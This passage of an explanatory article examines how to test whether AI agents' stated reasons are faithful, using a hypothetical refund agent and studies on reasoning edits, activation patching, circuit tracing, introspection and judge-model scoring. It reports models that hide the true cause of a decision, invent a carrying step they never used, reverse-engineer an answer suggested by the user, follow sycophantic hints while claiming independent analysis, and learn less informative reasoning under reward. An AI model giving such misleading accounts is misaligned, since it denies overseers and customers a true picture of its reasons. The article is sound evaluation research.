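A changed answer can also be misleading, because the model may only be copying an answer stated in the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each ending with a line that stated the answer. Adding errors to the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by 76 percentage points. With the answer line removed, the same kind of edit lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying that line. When the working was correct but the final line was wrong, models with 3 to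 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, while a model with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. The problem may therefore be minor in large models, and testers can avoid it by removing any sentence that states the decision.

These scores also make poor training targets, because they can rise while the reasoning gets worse. Some models in *CRoS* (2026) earned a reward when cutting their reasoning short changed their answer. They learned to write less informative reasoning, which left them guessing. Other models earned a reward when inserted errors misled them, and they explored and corrected themselves less.

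If the agent uses tools, the tester has to rerun everything after the edit, since a different thought can lead to a different action. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes this procedure, in which one step is replaced with a contradictory one and the agent generates new steps from there. The shop would need a copy of its order system for this test, which might otherwise issue real refunds.

### Reasoning that matters but leaves something out

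Suppose the shop makes an exception to R1 for faulty goods. A customer returns a kettle after 41 days with a blurry photo of a crack. If the customer is polite, the agent writes that the photo shows a fault, and it grants the refund. If the customer is angry, the agent writes that the photo shows no clear fault, and it refuses.

The sentence about the photo would pass any of these tests, because reversing it also reverses the decision. But tone determined what the agent wrote about the photo, and the reasoning never mentions tone. An operator who tested only the reasoning text would correctly conclude that the decision depended on it, but might wrongly conclude that the text gave the whole reason.

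Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, separate four properties that are easy to confuse here:

- Causal relevance: changing a written step changes the answer.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion really comes from the written steps, and not from some other factor that they cover up.
- Completeness: the text discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
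- Soundness: the reasoning follows the proper standards, such as logic or law.

The sentence about the photo affects the decision, but the reasoning is incomplete. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) similarly distinguishes tests of whether the answer depends on the written reasoning from tests of whether that reasoning omits information in the prompt that influenced the answer. A shop needs both kinds of test, and the second requires changing the customer's message as well as the agent's reasoning.

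*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation is a compressed account and can't reasonably be expected to include every influence, so a model that fails to mention a hint may be giving an incomplete explanation rather than a false one. Barez and colleagues agree that written reasoning need not describe every internal computation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. Their standard seems right in the kettle case. The agent could reasonably leave out how it recognized the photo as blurry, but it should disclose that it would have granted a polite customer the refund.

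Researchers often don't check whether a model's written reasoning is an accurate account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning, and 217 of them relied on the reasoning as such an account, either in their methods or in arguments about safety.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, every word or word fragment has a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers can record these numbers and overwrite them while the model is running. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they could run the refund agent on a polite message and an angry one, then copy the activations that seem to represent politeness from the polite run into the angry one. If this changed the agent's decision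 from a refusal to a refund, that would be good evidence that those activations influenced the decision.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared patching a model's activations with editing its written reasoning. The models followed chains of made-up facts, such as "the r of X is Y", and wrote down each intermediate result. For each step, the researchers knew what the final answer would be if that step had a different result. They then either rewrote the step or left its text unchanged and patched in the activations for the different result.

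Rewriting a step led Qwen3-4B to give the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and patching did so 76.9% of the time. Patching at random positions produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, so the effect was specific to the written steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps, and its patching score fell from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane may go too far in concluding that people should treat scores from text edits as upper bounds. When they patched the original fact in the prompt instead of the written step, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, so patching probably misses some real dependence. Text edits can also understate dependence when a model repairs the error, as von Recum's models did. Because patching and text edits can fail in different ways, agreement between them is more convincing than either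 score alone.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known comparison of a model's explanation with its internal computation uses a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for 36 + 59. It answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

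The researchers traced the computation with a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a more readable substitute, made of 30 million units called features, to replace part of the model. Each feature is active only on certain inputs, and people can often recognize what those inputs have in common. The researchers then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

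For 36 + 59, the graph showed several paths running in parallel:

- Features for the approximate size of the numbers led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.
- Later features combined the approximate size with the last digit to give 95.

The replacement might work differently from the real model, so the researchers tested the graph by suppressing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the features for approximate size left the last-digit path intact. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too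 much into the exact numbers.

Claude's explanation was partly right, because it did combine the 6 and the 9, apparently from a memorized table. But the researchers found no sign that it carried a 1 or added the tens separately. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add by a different process, so its explanations need not match how it adds. Claude explained addition as a sensible person would, much as GPT-4 did when explaining the agents at the disaster site.

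Barez and colleagues classify this example as an omission, and call explanations of this type "lossy, not false". This seems too generous, because Claude left out the approximate path and also described a carrying step that did not appear in the tracing. Claude gave this account after answering, so the example is evidence about explanations given on request, but only weak evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

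Tracing can also support a model's written reasoning. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and it reached the right result even when the user suggested a wrong one. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not compute, and the user suggested 4 as the problem's answer, the graph showed Claude working backward. It divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the result of its calculation, and in both cases its written working looked ordinary.

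### How much the tracing covered

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the loss occurs because the replacement reproduces the outputs of the original parts imperfectly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had a normalized error of 21.7%. The graphs represent the missing part as error terms, which influence other features but are themselves unexplained. One request for malicious software used scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace the reason for the refusal.

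The method also does not explain attention, the process by which the model moves information from one part of the text to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The same problem could easily arise with an agent that must pick the applicable rule from a list. The graph might show that the agent cited R1 because R1 was marked as relevant, but not whether the date or the customer's tone had led to the mark.

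This work dates from 2025, and better tools may well cover more. But a shop that rents a commercial model usually can't see the model's activations, so it would need the developer to run such tests.

### Models trained with known preferences

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building the cause of the decisions into a model themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

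```
score(option) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅
```

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. A character with a negative weight for ceiling height would prefer low ceilings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then gave the models new choices and used the decisions to estimate the weights the models gave each attribute. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had mostly worked. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations so that the models could not look back at their choices. Because the intended weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense either.

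In a second round of training, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. They then tested the models on the other half and on 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained. For the new characters, the models used their own default weights. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
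|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' own preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As a control, the researchers also asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, to report weights. Those weights correlated with the trained-in preferences at only 0.10 and −0.01.

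These results are some of the clearest evidence that models can report what drives their decisions. A correlation of 0.74 means that the reports account for about 55% of the variation in the weights (0.74 squared), up from 29% before practice. It doesn't mean that 74% of the explanations are right. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that used weights of 80, 40 and −20 but reported 40, 20 and −10 would score 1. Noise probably lowers the scores, because the researchers had only 50 decisions from which to estimate each set of trained-in weights. The highest correlation they know of in a similar study of people is about 0.80.

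The improvement on the models' own preferences is the most useful result for an operator, who wants to know about weights that nobody chose, but it is harder to interpret. Those preferences were not random, so common sense could help the models guess them. Practice may also have taught the models how to fill in this kind of report, for example by using negative numbers more readily. A good control would be to give a model the same practice with the wrong weights and measure how much of the improvement remained. Plunkett and colleagues note that they tested only choices between options with several attributes, not other kinds of internal process.

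A shop could adapt the design by training a copy of the refund agent on decisions in which tone has a known weight, then asking the copy what influenced it. If the copy never mentioned tone, the real agent's failure to mention it would be very weak evidence that tone had no influence.

### Whether the models look inward

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether their models were introspecting (examining their own internal states). Training a model to weight ceiling height might also have taught it to say that ceiling height matters, so it could answer without introspecting. Such a report would be accurate, but it might describe the model's usual behavior and miss what happened in a particular case. If the refund agent had learned that it generally applies R1, it could say so even in a conversation where the customer's tone decided the outcome.

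Other experiments test whether models have privileged access to their own states, a question on which Mayne's and Karvonen's experiments gave conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model that had been trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

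Some apparent introspection is only inference from the text a model has written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a report that a model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Later tests showed that the model's answer depended on the style of the text it had just written rather than the actual setting, so anyone reading the text could have made the same guess.

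Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input predicted some of these labels at least as well as the models did. When the researchers made another set of labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

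Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Lindsey inserted a concept into the activations of Claude models, and the models sometimes noticed the insertion. They could not test those models, so they used four open-weight ones and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model toward the concept. In this condition too, the models often reported that someone had altered their activations. They seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not what had caused it. That difference matters when an agent states its reason for a refusal, because an agent that notices something odd about the refusal still has to identify tone as the cause.

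Singh and colleagues also require that an introspective model represent its own states as states, and not merely react to them. This seems less important for an operator, because a simple alarm that reliably reported the influence of tone would be useful whether or not it counted as introspection.

Training may improve a model's access to its own internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what their features represent, how their activations affect one another and which words influenced an output. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. But the correct answers used in training came from existing tools for interpreting activations, so a model that learned them perfectly would also learn the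 tools' mistakes.

### Which level a reason describes

Even a complete record of a model's activations would need interpretation, so internal evidence is not a definitive standard for checking explanations. People have to decide what each feature stands for, and they get this wrong. Addition is an unusually easy case, since researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues still made numerous mistakes when they labeled features from examples of ordinary text. For instance, they mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for one that represents "the sum ends in 5". A feature that is active on angry messages might respond to capital letters, complaints or threats to leave a bad review rather than to anger, and nobody could test it on every possible message.

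Features can also be too specific. The same researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", but they found no feature that was active on all of them. The researchers often had to group related features by hand to get a usable description, and another researcher might group them differently.

Behind this lies a question about what counts as the reason at all. Several descriptions of one refusal could all be true:

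- The return was late under R1.
- The agent compared 41 with 30 and found it larger.
- Features for "about 40" and "over the limit" raised the probability of a refusal.
- Billions of multiplications produced the word "refuse".

A customer wants a reason stated in terms of rules and facts, and such a reason can be true even if it leaves out the multiplications. Barez and colleagues make this precise using causal abstraction: a simple account is faithful if its parts correspond to parts of the real computation and affect one another in the same way. For the refund agent, a tester could find the activations that represent the age of the purchase and replace them with activations that represent 20 days. If the agent then granted the refund, and if replacing the limit or the tone also had the effects that R1 implies, R1 would be accurate at the level of rules and facts.

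Lindsey and colleagues ran a very similar test. Claude correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". So "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a fair account of how Claude got the answer, although it leaves out the underlying arithmetic. The account is also incomplete, because the graph showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well. Parallel paths like this were common, so when an agent refuses a late return of opened software, there may be no single answer to whether it "really" used R1 or R2.

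An explanation should be tested on the claims it makes. "36 plus 59 is 95" is a good reason for writing 95 on a bill, however Claude does the addition. "I carried the 1" is a claim about the procedure, and evidence about the procedure counts against it. The refund agent that cites R1 makes no claim about its internal features, so it can't be wrong about them. But a customer's anger is a fact about the case, just as the date of purchase is, so an explanation that names the date but omits the anger is an inaccurate account of the facts behind the decision.

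## Turning judgments into a percentage, and checking the measure

Suppose the refund shop wants a single figure for the accuracy of its agent's explanations. It first has to define accuracy, and it decides that an explanation is accurate if the rule and the facts it gives are right, if together they require the decision, and if reruns of the case show that the decision depended on those facts and not on something the explanation leaves out, such as tone. The shop draws 200 of last month's decisions at random, one per customer. Graders check each explanation and accept 180, so the shop reports 90%.

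### What to count

The table divides the same 200 invented decisions in other ways.

| Unit | Accurate | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 180 | 200 | 90% |
| Refunds | 145 | 150 | 97% |
| Refusals | 35 | 50 | 70% |
| Refusals that the customer disputed | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| Rules cited in refusals | 48 | 60 | 80% |

All five figures are correct. Most readers of the report probably care about the figure for refusals, which is 70%, since few customers ask why they got their money back.

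Accuracy figures tend to be higher when the unit being judged is smaller. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) splits each explanation into single claims and checks each one, which helps show which kinds of claim are wrong. But if each explanation contains four claims, and each claim independently has a 97% chance of being right, only about 89% of explanations will be entirely right (0.97⁴).

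The percentage is lower for whole tasks than for single steps. If an agent takes ten steps and has a 90% chance of explaining each one correctly, independent of the others, it explains all ten correctly in about 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰). As with lists of cited rules, the true share could be much higher if the errors cluster in the same tasks, so the shop has to count the tasks in which every explanation is correct.

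Some scores measure the accuracy of predictions drawn from an explanation, though they look like a share of true statements. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model works out what an explanation implies about the explained model's behavior in new situations, and the researchers run the explained model to check these predictions. A score of 0.46 is the accuracy of the predictions, not the share of the explanation's statements that are true. The tests also differ between explanations because they come from each explanation's own claims. A cautious explanation could score well by implying very little, so the paper separately reports how much useful content each explanation has.

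### Scoring a whole run with rubrics

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that an explanation of an agent should cover the whole run, because failures often build up over several steps. They collected logs from 50 airline customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark and 33 web tasks in AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each log and marked whether the run satisfied or violated each of six rubrics. These covered whether the agent pursued the user's goal, kept to its plan, chose suitable tools, used them correctly, kept track of the state of the task, and recovered from errors. GPT-5 did not receive the outcome of the task, so it could not fault a run simply because it had failed.

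The researchers then compared how often each violation occurred in failed and successful runs. On the airline tasks, agents lost track of the state in 52.6% of failures and 19.4% of successes, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5% of the time. The abstract describes this 36-percentage-point difference as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which is a relative figure. The difference is a correlation, so losing track of the state may not have caused the failures.

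Some of the paper's task counts don't match its percentages. It lists 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but the percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures (10 of 19 is 52.6%, and 6 of 31 is 19.4%). With those counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers compared six rubrics. For the web tasks, the paper reports an accuracy of 17.39% but also 2 successes in 33 tasks, which would be 6%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which might come from partial credit.

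The paper's most dramatic result also comes from a small denominator. On the web tasks, the ratio for choosing the wrong tool is infinite because this violation occurred in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither of the two successes. Even if tool choice had nothing to do with success, there would be more than a 25% chance that neither successful run contained the violation.

Chaduvula and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-5's marks with human ones. They also use the rubrics to assess what the agent did, not what it said about its reasons. The refund shop could add a rubric for the accuracy of those reasons, and count a run as correct only if every reason the agent gave during the conversation was accurate.

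### How much the sample could mislead

Another 200 decisions would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample:

```
center     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the share that graders accepted, n is the number of explanations they graded, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

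| Accepted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give a range of 77% to 103% for 18 of 20, and a score above 100% is impossible. Samples of 20 are common in this field. For example, the strategy score of 0.90 for explanations of the Search agents at the disaster site comes from 18 of 20.

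The formula assumes the cases are independent. Ten decisions from one conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than ten decisions from ten customers.

### Routine cases

Only 20 of the 200 decisions were disputed refusals. The agent accurately explained 171 of the other 180, or 95%, so the overall 90% comes mostly from easy cases. If the share of disputed refusals fell from 10% to 5%, the overall figure would rise from 90% to 92.5% even if the agent did not change.

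The shop can instead sample 100 disputed refusals and 100 other decisions. Suppose the agent again explains 45% of the first group accurately and 95% of the second. The plain average of the two groups is 70%, which describes nothing in particular. To estimate the overall rate, the shop has to weight each group by its share of the month's decisions:

```
0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 95% = 90%
```

With these numbers, the interval for disputed refusals narrows from 26%–66% to 36%–55%. The overall figure stays about as precise as before, with a margin of roughly 4 points either way.

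Reviewing disputes is not enough to find the worst explanations, though, because a customer may well accept a false reason that sounds legitimate. The shop should also sample cases where the date and the customer's tone point to different decisions, and cases under each rarely used rule. If R3 applies to 1% of requests, a random sample of 200 requests will contain about two R3 cases.

### What graders see and how often they agree

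A grader who reads only "you bought this 41 days ago, and R1 allows 30" can judge only whether the reason sounds right, which rewards plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. A grader who also has the written policy and the order record can check the rule, the facts and whether the rule fits the facts. The grader also needs the results of the reruns to check whether the stated reason caused the decision.

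Two people should grade at least part of the sample separately. Their raw agreement can look good by accident. If each accepts 90% of explanations at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If the graders agree on 90% of explanations, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree no more often than they would by chance.

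Graders can also disagree because they apply different definitions. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined a gap that *Lie to Me* had reported between two automatic graders of the same 10,276 cases. One grader found that models acknowledged influential hints 82.6% of the time, and the other found 69.7%. The higher figure came from a list of 38 text patterns, with a panel of three language models to catch what the patterns missed. The patterns alone gave 74.4%. The lower figure came from Claude Sonnet 4, which Young asked to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

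Sycophancy hints caused the most disagreement. A model might write that a professor suggested B, and that it then analyzed the problem carefully and also arrived at B. The patterns counted this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet usually didn't, because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. For these hints, the patterns plus panel accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that the patterns plus panel rejected. Agreement was 56.5% and κ was 0.06.

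For two other types of hint, the same two graders agreed on 82.3% and 80.8% of cases. After correction for chance, the type with higher raw agreement had lower agreement (κ = 0.35, compared with 0.42 for the other type).

Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems more useful to an operator here. The hint had changed the answer in all these cases, so reasoning that presents the answer as the result of independent analysis misstates the cause, even though it mentions the professor.

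The choice of grader also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 models with the patterns plus panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. The two overall rates were 13 points apart, which is too much to attribute to sampling error, since their 95% Wilson intervals were 81.9%–83.3% and 68.8%–70.6%. These intervals don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of definition.

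Young had no human labels for these cases. *Lie to Me* relied on agreement between automatic graders because labeling so many cases by hand would have cost too much. But two automatic graders can make the same mistake, so researchers still have to compare a judge model's labels with human labels.

### A judge model checked against experts

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg (2025) did make this comparison in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They had language models explain the actions of trained agents in two simple simulations, one of them a spacecraft landing. Experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on soundness, meaning correct logic and physics, and on fidelity, meaning whether it named the inputs that most influenced the action. A standard attribution method supplied the list of influential inputs,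 so even the experts' fidelity scores depend on that method being right.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 then scored the landing agent's explanations, and a majority vote decided the result. The abstract reports a κ of 0.77, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones. The results table gives lower values, 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity.

The judges matched the experts' soundness score for 76.3% of explanations. The experts gave the top score to 148 of the 198 explanations, so giving every explanation the top score would have matched them almost as often (74.7%). The judges identified 25 of the 38 explanations that the experts rated unsound (66%), but gave the top score to about 18% of the 38. They identified only one of the 12 that the experts rated partly sound.

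Belouadah and colleagues traced some of these errors to fluency. If an explanation contained one specific, correct statement, the judges tended to overlook vague statements elsewhere in it. The judges could also read too literally, treating "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". This problem largely disappeared when the judge and the explainer came from the same model family. Using the same family helps with wording, but it might also make the judge less likely to count the explainer's mistakes as errors.

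The researchers then planted errors in explanations that had been correct, and the share of unsound explanations that the judges caught rose to 80% (76 of 95). This was probably because planted errors were easier to spot than the ones language models make on their own. If the results for the original 38 unsound explanations stayed the same, the judges caught 51 of the 57 planted errors, or 89%. The researchers attribute the rise to a more balanced test set, but balance shouldn't affect this share, because it counts only unsound explanations.

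Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested judge models entirely on planted errors. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step and replaced one step in each with an illogical version. In one test, a judge received the solution up to a certain step and assessed whether that step followed. In another, it received the whole solution and looked for an error.

| Judge | Illogical steps caught | Sound steps flagged | Sound whole solutions flagged |
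|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek caught the most errors but also raised the most false alarms on single steps. With whole solutions, every judge wrongly flagged at least 40% of the sound ones, and the judges located the planted error exactly in only 56% to 68% of cases. They were also poor at noticing omissions. When the researchers deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of a solution, the average completeness score was still about 3 out of 4. This is worrying for the refund shop, whose main concern is that the agent will leave out a reason. Newer judges may do better, but a shop would have to run a similar test to find out.

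### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the shop knows how often its judge model errs, it can correct the headline figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share of accurate explanations, q₁ the share of accurate explanations that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of inaccurate ones that it rejects. The judge then accepts this share overall:

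```
p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)
```

Solving for θ gives the corrected figure:

```
θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)
```

Suppose the shop's judge accepts 98% of accurate explanations and 40% of inaccurate ones, so q₀ is 0.60. If the judge accepts 90% of all explanations, the corrected share of accurate explanations is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1), or about 86%. In a set of 1,000 explanations, the judge would accept about 845 of the 862 accurate ones and 55 of the 138 inaccurate ones, for a total of 900.

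The shop has to estimate both error rates by having people grade some of the same explanations, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people have graded 50 accurate and 50 inaccurate explanations, and the judge has graded the sample of 200. Lee and colleagues' interval then runs from about 76% to 99%, compared with 85% to 93% for the uncorrected figure. Even if the judge graded a million decisions, the margin would still be about 9 points either way, because the estimates of the error rates would be no more precise.

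With so few human labels, the judge is hardly worth using. If people graded 100 randomly chosen explanations and accepted 86, the Wilson interval would be 78% to 91%. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge gives a more precise estimate than human grading alone. They also suggest using a small pilot to choose which kind of explanation to label more of. In this example, most of the extra uncertainty comes from the 98% rate, because it applies to far more explanations than the 40% rate does.

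The denominator of the correction, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts accurate and inaccurate explanations equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. In the example, J is 0.58. The Luxembourg judges gave full marks to about 84% of the fully sound explanations and about 31% of the others, so their J was roughly 0.53.

Comparing two agents is riskier because a judge can have very different error rates for different models, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one model's error rates to correct both scores can reverse the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected estimate favored the less accurate model with high confidence.

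The refund shop could run into this when it updates its agent. Suppose 86% of the new version's explanations are still accurate, but it writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts 60% of the inaccurate ones instead of 40%. The judge would then accept about 93% of all explanations. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 91%, so accuracy would appear to have risen by 5 points when it hadn't changed. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with an interval, before sharing error rates between them. The shop should take the same care with disputed refusals, since error rates measured on routine cases may not apply to them.

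### Testing the measure on known causes

A corrected score still only estimates what the shop's graders would have said. To check whether the test detects unfaithful explanations, researchers can plant the true reason for an answer themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this by changing what a model believes. For example, they can make one copy of a model believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another believe that she is a lawyer. Both copies should say no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

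A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher. The researchers call the share of pairs in which it does so diagnosticity. They tested seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using four kinds of task. No metric was significantly better than a coin toss (0.50) on every task with both models. Paraphrasing the reasoning came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, but significantly so in only five. The table gives results for five metrics that apply to written reasoning.

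| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Multi-step questions, Qwen | Multi-step questions, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Add a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

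Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen on fact-checking, but for Gemma it failed to favor the faithful explanation in 72% of pairs. A metric that passes this test with one model can't be assumed to work with another, so the shop would need to validate its measure on the model its own agent uses. Larger Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement.

The two metrics missing from the table scored far worse, but their scores are misleading. The test that inserts a random word and looks for it in the explanation scored 0.000 everywhere. It gives only a pass or a fail, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The researchers had written most of the explanations in advance, so neither explanation in a pair was likely to mention the inserted word. The zero shows that the test failed to distinguish between the explanations in each pair, but not that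 it rated the false one higher. The predictability test scored between 0.005 and 0.077, probably for a similar reason. When Zaman and Srivastava compared pass-or-fail versions of four metrics with versions that measure changes in probability, the probability versions always did better. For the metric that cuts the reasoning short, the pass-or-fail version scored 0.03 on fact-checking with Qwen, and the probability version scored 0.75.

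Planting a belief in a model can also fail. To test for this, the researchers checked which explanation each altered model assigned a higher probability. It was the faithful one nearly every time on fact-checking, but less than half the time on a task about analogies. The models may not have adopted the planted beliefs on the analogy task, so its results provide little evidence about the metrics.

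The shop could build its own version. It would copy the agent, replace R1 in the copy's instructions with a rule to refuse angry customers, and confirm with reruns that the copy follows the new rule. Then it would write two explanations for the copy's refusal of an angry customer at 41 days, one citing the customer's tone and the other citing R1. If the measure scores the explanation citing R1 higher, it is rewarding plausibility.

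### Controls, repeats and second measures

A control that takes less work is to shuffle the explanations, so that each decision is paired with an explanation written for a different one. An accurate measure should score these much lower. Suppose rule R1 is the right reason for 80% of refusals and R2 for the other 20%, and the agent always cites the right one. After shuffling, 68% of refusals would still have an explanation that cites the right rule (0.8² + 0.2²). A score of 90% for citing the right rule is much less impressive if shuffled explanations score 68% than if they score zero.

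*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute an explanation. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues randomized a model's internal numbers. Methods that produced the same explanation before and after the randomization could not have been explaining anything about that model.

Prediction tests need such controls as well. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models acting as observers often make nearly the same predictions with or without an explanation, apparently because they rely on what they already know about the task. Hiding the category names is meant to prevent this, but the paper finds that an uninformative explanation can then receive credit just for revealing them.

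The shop should also run the whole evaluation more than once because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, explanations can vary between runs just as decisions do. From a single run, the shop can't tell whether a score of 90% means that the agent always explains the same nine cases in ten correctly and always gets the tenth wrong, or that every explanation has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. In the first case, the agent has a specific fault that the shop can look for, while in the second it is slightly unreliable with every customer.

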